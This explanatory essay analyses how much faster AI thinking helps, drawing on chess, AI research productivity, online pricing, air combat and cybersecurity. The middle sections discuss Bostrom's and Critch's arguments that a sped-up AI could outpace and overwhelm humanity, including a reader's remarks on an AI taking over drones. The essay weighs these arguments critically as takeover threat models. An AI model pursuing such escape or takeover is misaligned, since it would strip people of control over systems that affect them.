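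Language models still control robots slowly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best model fully finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on one test with real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115, mostly because of failed attempts; a single attempt takes about three minutes. Playground calculates that if progress continues at the pace of the past three months, the best model will finish nine in ten of these tasks within a year, in about three minutes each. The time per completed task would fall entirely because the model failed less often, with no gain in reaction speed.

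In RoboColiseum, a simulated robot contest, one complete system averaged 16.7 planning decisions in 32.5 minutes, or about one every two minutes. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that it needed 35.6 decisions and 58 minutes when the researchers stopped telling it how far each movement had missed its target. This feedback therefore saved almost half the time without making the model think faster.

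A robot that has to keep its balance can't wait even one second for its next command. Engineers solve this much as Wen and colleagues do, by giving the quick decisions to a faster system. In tests in July 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller, a separate program that had already learned to move the robot. The language model decides where to go, and the controller keeps the robot upright.

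Even models built for robots are slow enough to cause problems. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trains models that produce a short sequence of movements at a time. Its robots used to carry out one sequence, then stand still while the model computed the next. The pauses wasted time and also hurt the model's performance, because its training data contained no such pauses. The company's newer method computes the next sequence while the robot is still carrying out the current one, and joins the two smoothly. The robot finishes its tasks considerably sooner, although the model runs no faster.

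## Thinking faster as distinct from reacting faster

An agent that thinks faster than its opponent can reach the same decision sooner, or it can take just as long and think more before it acts:

thinking done = thinking speed × time available

A mind ten times as fast as a person's could solve a one-minute problem in six seconds, or fit ten minutes of thought into one minute. A faster camera only lets an agent start sooner, but a faster mind can also make better decisions, even in contests where nobody has to hurry. The benefit depends on how much extra thought improves a decision. Board games give the best measurements of this because time limits are easy to change and Elo ratings show the effect.

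### Thinking time and playing strength

A chess program searches through possible continuations, scores the positions at the end and picks the move that leads to the best result its opponent can't prevent. Doubling its time extends the search by as much as doubling the computer's speed would.

In 2016, the computer-chess tester Andreas Strangmüller made the program Komodo 9.3 play against itself, with one copy getting twice as much time as the other. Going from 10 to 20 seconds a game, plus a small bonus for each move, added about 140 Elo points. Each further doubling added less, and the eighth, from about 21 minutes to 43, added only about 50. Together, the eight doublings multiplied the thinking time by 256 and added roughly 770 points.

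Part of this decline comes from chess itself. Two very strong programs draw most of their games, which keeps the expected score near one half even if one searches much deeper. Self-play also tends to exaggerate the gains, because the slower copy makes just the kind of mistake that the faster copy finds by searching slightly deeper. As a rough guide, if a doubling in speed adds 60 points in a long game, a program ten times as fast as its twin has an advantage of 3.3 doublings, or 200 points, and an expected score of 0.76.

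Better knowledge can replace a lot of this thinking. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) rated DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero with and without search. Its rating was 5,185 when it had five seconds to search for each move, and 3,055 when its neural network picked moves without any search. The lower rating is only about 90 points below that of the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which searched on a large cluster of computers. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that in Hex, a simpler board game, a program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search.

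Strong human players also do much of their thinking very quickly. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied tournaments of blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. Although the players had less than 5 percent of the usual time, their blitz results accounted for up to 81 percent of the variation in their ordinary ratings. Most of the difference in skill between a master and a club player therefore remains when they have hardly any time to calculate.

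People still benefit from having more time. A correlation compares players who are all equally rushed, so it doesn't measure how many more mistakes they make than they would in a slow game. Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a chess program to check grandmasters' games for blunders, and found more and bigger ones in rapid games than in slow ones. World champion Garry Kasparov sometimes played several strong opponents at once, which left him much less time for each move. Gobet and Simon (1996) estimated that this lowered his playing strength by about 100 rating points.

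Computers beat Kasparov at fast chess before they beat him at slow chess. In May 1994, the program Fritz 3 beat him in a five-minute game in Munich. That August, Chess Genius, running on an ordinary personal computer, knocked him out of a London tournament with 25 minutes per player. With two hours for the first 40 moves, Kasparov still beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. He lost at the same time limit in 1997, 3½–2½, to an improved Deep Blue that examined up to 200 million positions a second.

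A chess player with two hours for 40 moves has three minutes a move, and one with five minutes for the same 40 moves has seven or eight seconds. The chess program Fritz also searched less deeply with so little time, but a hurried person sometimes overlooks a piece they could win in two moves, and a program never does. Shorter games help the machine when having less time weakens the person's play more than the machine's.

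In Go, shorter time limits seem to have helped the human at first. When AlphaGo played the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, it won all five formal games, in which each player had an hour plus extra periods of 30 seconds. They also played five informal games with only the 30-second periods, and Fan Hui won two. AlphaGo relied on search to correct its initial choice of moves, so perhaps playing quickly hurt it more than it hurt a professional with decades of pattern recognition. But the sample is tiny. If the time limits made no difference and the two losses fell at random among the ten games, both would have been in informal games 22 percent of the time.

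### The argument from a sped-up mind

Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a machine that has the general intelligence of a capable person but runs many times faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could do 50,000 hours of thinking in a five-hour afternoon. That is nearly six years without sleep, enough for a doctoral thesis. A cup falling one metre takes 0.45 seconds to reach the floor, which would feel like 75 minutes to such a mind. *Superintelligence 5* notes that it might cope with the slowness of the physical world partly by being very small, or by living in a virtual world.

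In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) uses film to make the same point. Critch describes spending about 12 years trying to persuade people that AI could destroy humanity. They would ask how it might happen, think of a way to prevent that particular scenario, and feel safe again. So Critch began showing them a film of a station platform in extreme slow motion, where the people look almost like statues, and asking them to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world decide and act ten million times faster than people. The year would last ten million years for the machines, and humans would be about as able to intervene as plants are.

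Critch had tried this comparison on around 30 people and shown the film to about half of them. Those who saw it spent much longer thinking up their own examples of what could go wrong. This is evidence that the film persuades people, but the argument behind it still needs separate support.

Bostrom says the components of a computer are ten million times faster than neurons. A reader of Critch's post traced the figure to a chip that runs a billion cycles a second and a neuron that fires about a hundred times a second. But those are the speeds of parts, and a thought takes many steps in a brain or a computer. The fast language models of 2026 write only about 80 times as fast as an advanced typist. Another reader thought 100 times was plausible and that Critch's argument still mostly worked at that speed. One reader estimated that the film slows events by only about 26 times, and the people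 in it already look helpless.

The argument then assumes that the fast mind thinks as well as a person does. Such a mind could use its extra time on any problem a person could work on, including how to get more computers.

For faster thinking to help, more thinking also has to produce better results. It does in chess, with diminishing returns, and the same seems likely in programming, law or military planning, where people with a deadline often want more time. A reader of Critch's post gave the example of conversation, where a fast mind could consider several replies, look up the facts and study the other person's face before each sentence, and still seem to answer at once.

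Finally, the gains must not be lost while the machine waits for slower things, and they must be worth more than the extra speed costs. If all these conditions hold, the fast mind has an advantage in nearly everything, including contests that don't reward acting first. A rival company or army would in effect face an opponent that had years to prepare for every meeting.

### Vinge's dog

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge raised the best-known objection in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He expected the answer to be no, and called a mind that is merely a faster human "weak superhumanity", to distinguish it from one that is better in kind.

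The example is convincing about dogs, because speed multiplies the abilities an agent has but can't supply a missing one. A dog has no language in which to state a theorem, so extra time only gives it more of the kinds of thoughts it already has. Similarly, a chess program that gave no value to king safety would keep exposing its king even in long games, except when its search happened to reach the resulting disaster.

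But a human mind can write down what it works out and build on it the next day. Science has advanced enormously over the past thousand years, while human brains have hardly changed. A fast human-level mind could presumably make some of that progress in much less time. So Vinge's dog is a weak objection to the claim that such a mind would beat ordinary people, though it is a good objection to the claim that speed alone could produce any insight.

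The returns to faster thinking might still fall steeply. A commenter on the reading group's summary compared lists of important discoveries with the growth of science, and estimated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed poor organisation, arguing that researchers in a field can follow only a limited number of papers. Others replied that earlier scientists had solved the easy problems. One of them, a physicist, had published a simple experiment on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and found that each later experiment had to be far more complicated.

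If the easy problems have run out, a fast mind faces the same harder problems as everybody else, but if attention limits science, it gains a great deal because it can read everything itself. *Superintelligence 5* similarly points out that a person whose mind runs ten times faster can look up a fact in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side are only a little quicker than one.

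### What speed costs

Running faster uses more energy, especially for movement. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a drone that flew 100 times as fast would need 10,000 times as much energy to reach that speed. It would also break, because its motors weren't designed to go that fast. A reader of Critch's post used this example to argue that an AI that took over existing drones would have to fly them at roughly their normal speed, however fast it thought.

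Thinking is not subject to such a square law, but it produces heat that a computer must get rid of. Signals also cannot travel faster than light. A message through optical fibre takes about 100 ms to reach the far side of the world. To a mind running ten million times faster than a person, that would feel like 11 or 12 days, so the mind's parts would have to be close together or work mostly independently.

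An agent can avoid some of these drawbacks by running only part of its mind fast. The language-model agents that pair a slow planner with a quick reactive model already do this. The quick part gives good reactions, but the general advantage that Bostrom and Critch describe requires the whole mind to be fast.

### Amdahl's law

A fast mind will spend some of its time waiting for experiments to finish, for parts to arrive and for people to answer. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how much such waiting matters. Amdahl was writing about computers with many processors, but the arithmetic works for any job that has a part nobody can speed up:

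overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part became. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, 90 of them spent thinking. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, those 90 hours shrink to 0.9 and the other 10 remain, so the job takes 10.9 hours and is 9.2 times faster. If thinking took only 50 of the 100 hours, the job still takes 50.5 hours and is about twice as fast.

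| Share of the job that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The last two columns hardly differ unless nearly all of the job is thinking. In most work, thinking ten million times faster, Critch's figure, would therefore help little more than thinking 100 times faster, at least while the work keeps its present form.

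But the slow share of a job depends partly on how the job is organised. In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, pointed out that people with a faster machine tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A fast mind could likewise spend a subjective month choosing the one experiment that settles a question, where a person would run five. It could also hold thousands of conversations at once, so that no single slow reply stops its work. A reader of Critch's post noted that if waiting for people is what holds AI systems back, those that manage without people will outcompete those that don't.

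### Fast workers in an AI company

AI research is a useful test case here because it needs both thought and waiting. Researchers have ideas and write code, then computers spend hours or weeks training a model to test each idea. Forecasts of very rapid AI progress usually depend on what would happen if machines came up with the ideas and wrote the code at high speed.

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question backwards, by asking how much a company would lose if its staff became slower. They compare three imaginary companies that have the same total computing power to spend, measured in years of work by Nvidia's H100 chip:

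| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | nobody above today's median | as today | all as good as today's best |
| Computing | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. AutomatedCorp is that company after AI has taken over the research. It has 200,000 AI copies that each work 50 times as fast as a person, so each does 50 years of work in one calendar year.

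Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match it in a tenth of the year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks that slower workers would cripple a company but faster ones would barely help it has to explain why speed would stop mattering at today's level. Researchers 50 times slower than us could make the same comparison, and they would be wrong to conclude that our speed was useless.

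Under Amdahl's law, making part of a job 50 times faster speeds up the whole job 20 times only if that part is 97 percent of the job. A gain of ten requires 92 percent. AutomatedCorp also has better and more numerous workers, so its gain doesn't have to come entirely from speed. Only part of the factor of 50 comes from thinking faster. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three, and some of the rest comes from handing easy steps to smaller, quicker models.

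The comparison could also be lopsided. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a farmer who would lose most of the wheat with 100 times less water but gain little from 100 times more. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the computing power available to it has grown more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years without progress stopping. A reader of *Slow corporations* on LessWrong replied that the real limit is the number of experiments close to the size of the best current models, and that this number hasn't grown. If one such experiment uses 1 percent of the computing budget, each of the three companies can run at most 100. AutomatedCorp would prepare each experiment very well, but it would still have to wait a week for a training run, which would feel like a year.

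This objection probably lowers the estimate without removing the gain. Researchers often learn from small, cheap experiments which large ones are worth running, and fast workers could do far more of that. In a model of Greenblatt's that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes, progress depends on both ingredients:

rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

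With computing fixed, 50 times as much labour gives 50^0.55, or 8.6 times the progress. That is less than half of Greenblatt's 20. But the model counts labour as a single quantity, so the result depends on how much 50 fast copies are worth compared with 50 people. Unlike Amdahl's formula, this one sets no ceiling on progress, because it assumes that more thought can always make up for some missing experiments. Neither formula is based on an experiment that made researchers much faster, and until recently nobody could have run one.

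### What AI research has measured

An early measurement came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its RE-Bench (2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a training program run faster. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and twice as high with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

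The agents of 2024 could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts, so they could make far more attempts in 32 hours. They gained less from that time than the experts did because they got stuck or kept making small changes to an approach that wasn't working. This is a milder form of Vinge's dog, and it shows that a large lead in speed can disappear when the slower side makes better use of extra time. Those agents are now two years old, so the result is weak evidence of how current ones would do.

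A test from August 2026 found a similar weakness in much stronger agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had worked on the questions for months, then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

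The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. Lack of time was not the reason. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course afterwards, and stopped with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent. Other AI systems had pointed out many of the flaws in their reviews, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A third run, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

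Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading a machine's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the agents left time unused, so more speed would hardly have helped them.

Agents have improved quickly on well-defined tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of the company's research tasks that agents complete without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), that share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. In October, success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs a finished model for its users.

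Amdahl's law gives a rough limit on the speedup these success rates allow. If agents did 46 percent of the work instantly and people did the remaining 54 percent at their old pace, the whole would go 1 / 0.54, or 1.85, times as fast. Faster agents wouldn't raise this limit, but a success rate of 79 percent on everything would raise it to 4.8. The true gain is reduced by the time people spend checking the work and clearing up after failures, and increased by the useful things agents do that no one would have had time for. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research staff already got 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own in September.

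METR has also begun to measure speed directly. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two AI models to help them make a training script run faster. Each person had eight hours of active working time. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence than researchers' own estimates of the time they save. But it was a pilot on a single task that a computer can score, and it compared two models, so the gain over working without AI is presumably larger. It also didn't test whether the speed-up came from the newer model thinking faster or thinking better.

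The broadest estimate covers a whole company, Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their findings. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. When METR included all developers' models in its analysis, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

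Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and after allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's own share below half. In the model above, doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times the labour if computing power stays fixed, but only twice the labour if computing power doubles too. The disagreement is partly about how to divide the credit between AI and computing power, because the extra computers would have been less useful without the extra ideas to test on them.

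A doubling is far below the 20 times of AutomatedCorp, but Anthropic's research in 2026 was not fully automated. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, could fully automate AI research, although it was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers. People therefore still did the parts that agents couldn't, which limited the overall speed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. If the human share of the work keeps shrinking, Amdahl's law implies that each further reduction of the same size has a larger effect. Going from 50 to 40 percent raises the maximum speed-up from 2 to 2.5, and going from 20 to 10 percent raises it from 5 to 10.

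### The pace of people and organisations

Research is only the first step in changing most people's lives. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, so they consider fast progress on checkable tasks a poor guide to progress on the rest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, and that safety is a major reason for the delay.

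Their position fits Amdahl's law well. A hospital that has to retrain its staff, satisfy a regulator and win over its patients won't do so 100 times sooner just because its software thinks 100 times faster. The position is weakest where a company can use AI without asking anyone else, as in software and in AI research itself. There the organisation that has to change is small, and it loses ground to competitors if it changes slowly.

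Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much sooner, but clinical trials take years because patients' bodies respond at their usual speed and regulators want to see the results. Suppose a drug takes ten years, four for discovery and six for trials. Making discovery 100 times faster cuts the total to just over six years, a speed-up of only 1.7 times. Kapoor and colleagues say that many people end their analysis there, when they should also ask which parts of a trial have to take so long and whether some testing could happen in simulation. If a better design also halved the length of the trials, the drug would arrive in about three years. A faster mind could help find that design, but doctors, patients and regulators would have to agree to use it.

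## Which other fields reward fast reactions

Faster thinking shortens a clinical trial only slightly, while a lead of a few microseconds can decide a race on a stock exchange. Most fields lie somewhere in between. Fast reactions should pay most where five conditions hold:

1. **Opportunities expire quickly.** A lead of 200 ms matters if an opening lasts half a second, but not if it lasts a week.
2. **The first to act keeps the gain.** Being first earns little if rivals can copy the action later and take most of the benefit.
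3. **The surroundings respond as fast as the agent.** Otherwise the agent spends most of its time waiting, as Amdahl's law describes.
4. **Adequate judgement can be prepared beforehand.** Someone has to be able to write a rule or train a program that is good enough without further thought, and the information it uses has to be current.
5. **No rule cancels the speed difference**, as batch auctions would in share trading.

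High-frequency trading meets all five conditions, but it is one of the cases that suggested them, so they have to be tested on other fields.

### Online retail

Online shops use software to change their prices, and some do it far more often than others. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They call the shops A to E without revealing which is which:

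| Shop | Can change prices | Price of the same product, compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | within an hour | – |
| B | within an hour | 6.6% higher |
| C | once a day | 9.6% higher |
| D | once a week | 28% higher |
| E | once a week | 33% higher |

To find out whether the fast shops were reacting to the slow ones, Brown and MacKay looked at 348 price changes that shop D made early on a Sunday. They compared what followed with weeks in which D could have changed the price of the same product but didn't. In the 72 hours after a change at D, shop A made 13 percent more price changes than usual and B made 34 percent more.

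Most of these responses took two or three days. That would be far too slow for a trading firm, but it is fast enough here because D can't answer until the following Sunday.

A simple case of their model shows why this raises prices. Two shops sell similar products that cost them nothing, and each one's sales depend on both prices:

units sold = 1 − own price + rival's price

If both shops set their prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1. If one shop can instead see the other's price and respond before many customers have bought anything, its most profitable response is (1 + rival's price) / 2, so it undercuts any price above 1. The slow shop knows this and does best by charging 1.5, and the fast shop then charges 1.25. The slow shop sells 0.75 units and earns 1.13, while the fast one sells 1.25 units and earns 1.56.

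The fast shop profits by moving second, much like the rock-paper-scissors robot, but here the slower shop also earns more than before, because customers pay higher prices. In a letter to Britain's competition authority, MacKay and Brown describe the slower shops as "giving up" on price competition without any collusion.

Brown and MacKay fitted a larger version of this model to the five real shops and calculated what would happen if all of them set prices simultaneously. They estimated that differences in speed raise average prices by 5.2 percent. The fastest shop's market share rises from 28.2 to 31.4 percent and its profit by 22 percent. The second-fastest shop's share falls from 31.4 to 27.5 percent because the fastest shop undercuts it, but its profit still rises by 6 percent because prices are higher.

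The hourly records are good evidence that the faster shops charge less and respond to their slower rivals. The profit figures are less certain, because Brown and MacKay had to estimate market shares from Google searches and assumed in their model that speed affects prices in the way the theory describes. Efficient warehouses might also explain why a company charges less and invests more in software. Brown and MacKay reply that the medicines are small and light, and that all five shops probably pay similar wholesale prices.

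In theory, a fast shop can raise prices further by committing to a pricing rule. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) considers a shop whose software undercuts its rival whenever the rival charges less than a target price. Even a rival that cares only about its immediate profit then makes the most by charging the target price. In some cases, customers end up worse off than if the two shops had colluded.

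Differences in timing can also help customers. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) models pricing algorithms that may update at different moments, and finds that this makes them less likely to collude. So a speed difference may raise prices by discouraging a slow shop from competing, or lower them by disrupting collusion.

A pricing rule is easy to prepare in advance, but it still needs some judgement. Brown and MacKay mention two booksellers on Amazon who each set prices based on the other's. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first one's. Each round of updates multiplied the price by about 1.27, until it reached nearly $24 million. Starting from $100, that would take 52 rounds.

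Governments can limit how often sellers change prices, but this doesn't necessarily help customers. Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) finds that the stations' margin on petrol, after taxes and the wholesale price, rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, but finds no significant effect on diesel. According to ZEW's *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation* (2026), smaller chains and independent stations raised their margins more than the large chains did.

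One possible reason is that a station can't reverse a price cut until the next noon, so it starts high and is reluctant to cut. The first study appeared in the same month as the rule, during an energy crisis, so the long-run effect could differ.

Online retail only partly meets the conditions. Shops can prepare their pricing rules in advance, and in most markets no law limits how often they use them. But a price difference can last for days, and shoppers take time to notice it. Repricing every hour instead of every week seems quite valuable, but repricing every microsecond would add almost nothing.

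### Air combat

Close air combat seems to reward fast reactions much more, because a chance to shoot may last less than a second and a pilot who is shot down can't try again. In August 2020, the US military research agency DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighter jets. Heron Systems' winning program, Falco, then beat a human Air Force pilot 5–0, according to *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* (Host, 2020).

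If the two were equally good, the program would win 5–0 only 3 percent of the time, so Falco was almost certainly better than this pilot under these rules. It is less clear how much of its advantage came from reaction speed. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) points out that the programs had perfect information about the fight, which the organisers could only partly simulate for the pilot, call sign Banger.

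Falco also aimed extremely well. The event's co-host, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school, called its targeting "superhuman" but said the simulation was far from real F-16 training (Aviation Today, 2020). In a real fight, no pilot or program knows the exact state of both aircraft.

To score a hit, an aircraft had to keep its opponent inside a cone one degree wide. At a distance of 900 metres, the cone is about 16 metres across, roughly the length of an F-16. An opponent crossing it at 200 metres per second would be inside for only 80 ms, so a pilot who waited to see it there before firing would always be too late. The pilot has to turn with the opponent and predict where it will be. A program given exact positions can predict this far more accurately, even if it reacts no faster.

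Researchers could separate these advantages with the same kind of experiment that slowed down the game-playing programs. They could give Falco a 230 ms delay, then blur its information about the opponent, and count its wins each time. The accounts of the trials don't mention such a test.

Since then, AI has flown real fighters. In May 2024, an AI-controlled F-16 carrying the Air Force secretary chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The test most relevant to the objection about perfect information came in April 2026, when an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to fly a modified F-16 into position against a T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). Earlier tests had relied more on simulated information about the target.

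These intercepts show that an AI agent can work with a real sensor, but the T-38 was a target for it to approach, and the report doesn't describe it as fighting back. Other tests in 2026 also demonstrated abilities without measuring an advantage over people:

- In July, the US Air Force announced the first firing of a real air-to-air missile by one of its uncrewed fighters, as Udinmwen (2026), in *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions*, reports.
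- In the same month, DARPA (2026) announced that AI had flown a converted standard F-16, with a human pilot on board who could take over at the flip of a switch.
- On 26 October, two uncrewed FQ-44A jets flew coordinated combat manoeuvres under AI control, according to Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *FQ-44A Fury*.
- In November, the Swedish manufacturer Saab said that its AI agents had flown a Gripen E fighter in scenarios where the opponents are too far apart to see each other (Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*).

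Reflexes matter less at such long distances. A missile averaging 1,000 metres per second takes 40 seconds to reach an aircraft 40 km away, so reacting 200 ms sooner saves half a percent of that time. Deciding when to fire, when to turn away and which of several contacts is an enemy matters far more. DARPA's next programme focuses on this kind of combat. Its manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it in a real war.

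### Missile defence

A ship's last defence against a missile is often an automatic gun. Suppose the gun can hit targets up to 1,500 metres away. A missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses that distance in 5 seconds, and one flying three times as fast crosses it in 1.7 seconds. A person may need half a second just to choose between several buttons, and would still have to aim. Navies therefore let the gun detect, track and fire by itself once the crew switches it to automatic.

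All five conditions hold in those last seconds. The missile will soon hit, destroying it ends the threat, the gun turns quickly, and an object flying straight at the ship at that speed is rarely anything but a missile. The crew has also switched the gun to automatic, so no one has to approve each shot.

Identifying aircraft is harder at longer range. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had minutes rather than seconds to decide, and the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. So time pressure can lead people to misjudge a situation even when they have quick, accurate information.

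### Speed and outdated information in the Iran war

The opposite problem, a fast process using wrong information, may have occurred in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. One strike in the war hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

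The cause is in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

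If outdated intelligence was the cause, faster processing could not have prevented the mistake. The information behind a strike is as old as the data plus the time taken to act on it:

age of information = age of the data + time to decide and strike

If a picture of a building is a year old, cutting the time to decide and strike from ten hours to one reduces the picture's age at the time of the strike by about 0.1 percent. Taking a new picture would reduce it by almost a year.

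Speed also has little value against a building, because a building doesn't move. Hurrying makes sense against a mobile missile launcher, which may be gone in ten minutes, but taking an hour to check a fixed target usually does much less harm than hitting a school. Checking was possible despite the number of targets. Half an hour for each of 1,000 targets is 500 hours of work, which about 21 people working at a time could finish in one day around the clock. An army can add people to that task if its commanders are willing to wait for them.

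None of this shows what went wrong in Minab. People planned air strikes with outdated maps long before AI, and a slower process might have led to the same error. But a system that handles more targets in a day can repeat an error more often before anyone notices, as Knight Capital's server did with its orders.

### Computer security

Attackers and defenders of computer networks both act through software, so their actions take effect almost at once. An intruder who gets into one computer usually tries to move on to others. The security company CrowdStrike calls the time this takes the breakout time. Its *2025 Global Threat Report* gives an average of 48 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2024, and 51 seconds for the fastest. In its *2026 Global Threat Report*, the average for 2025 is 29 minutes and the fastest is 27 seconds.

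If the defender disconnects the first computer within the breakout time, the damage stays there. An analyst who took 40 minutes to respond would have been in time for the average intrusion in 2024 but too late in 2025. No analyst could have stopped the fastest intrusions, but a program that disconnects a computer automatically might have. CrowdStrike sells such programs and sees only some of the world's intrusions, so its averages may not be typical.

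Many intrusions go on for much longer. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that organisations took an average of 241 days to find and contain a breach, and that those that used AI and automation extensively were about 80 days faster. Well-run organisations may be more likely to buy these tools, so the tools may not account for all 80 days. Most of the 241 days pass before anyone notices the intruder. During that time the defender has nothing to react to, and better detection would help more than a quicker response.

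AI can also speed up the attack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a campaign against about 30 organisations. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, a pace human attackers couldn't match. But the group got into only a few of its targets. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results.

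Attackers can tolerate such mistakes more easily than defenders can. A failed attempt usually does an attacker little harm, but a defender who disconnects a computer by mistake interrupts somebody's work, which is a nuisance in an office and dangerous in a hospital. An automatic defense therefore needs to be right much more often than an automatic attack.

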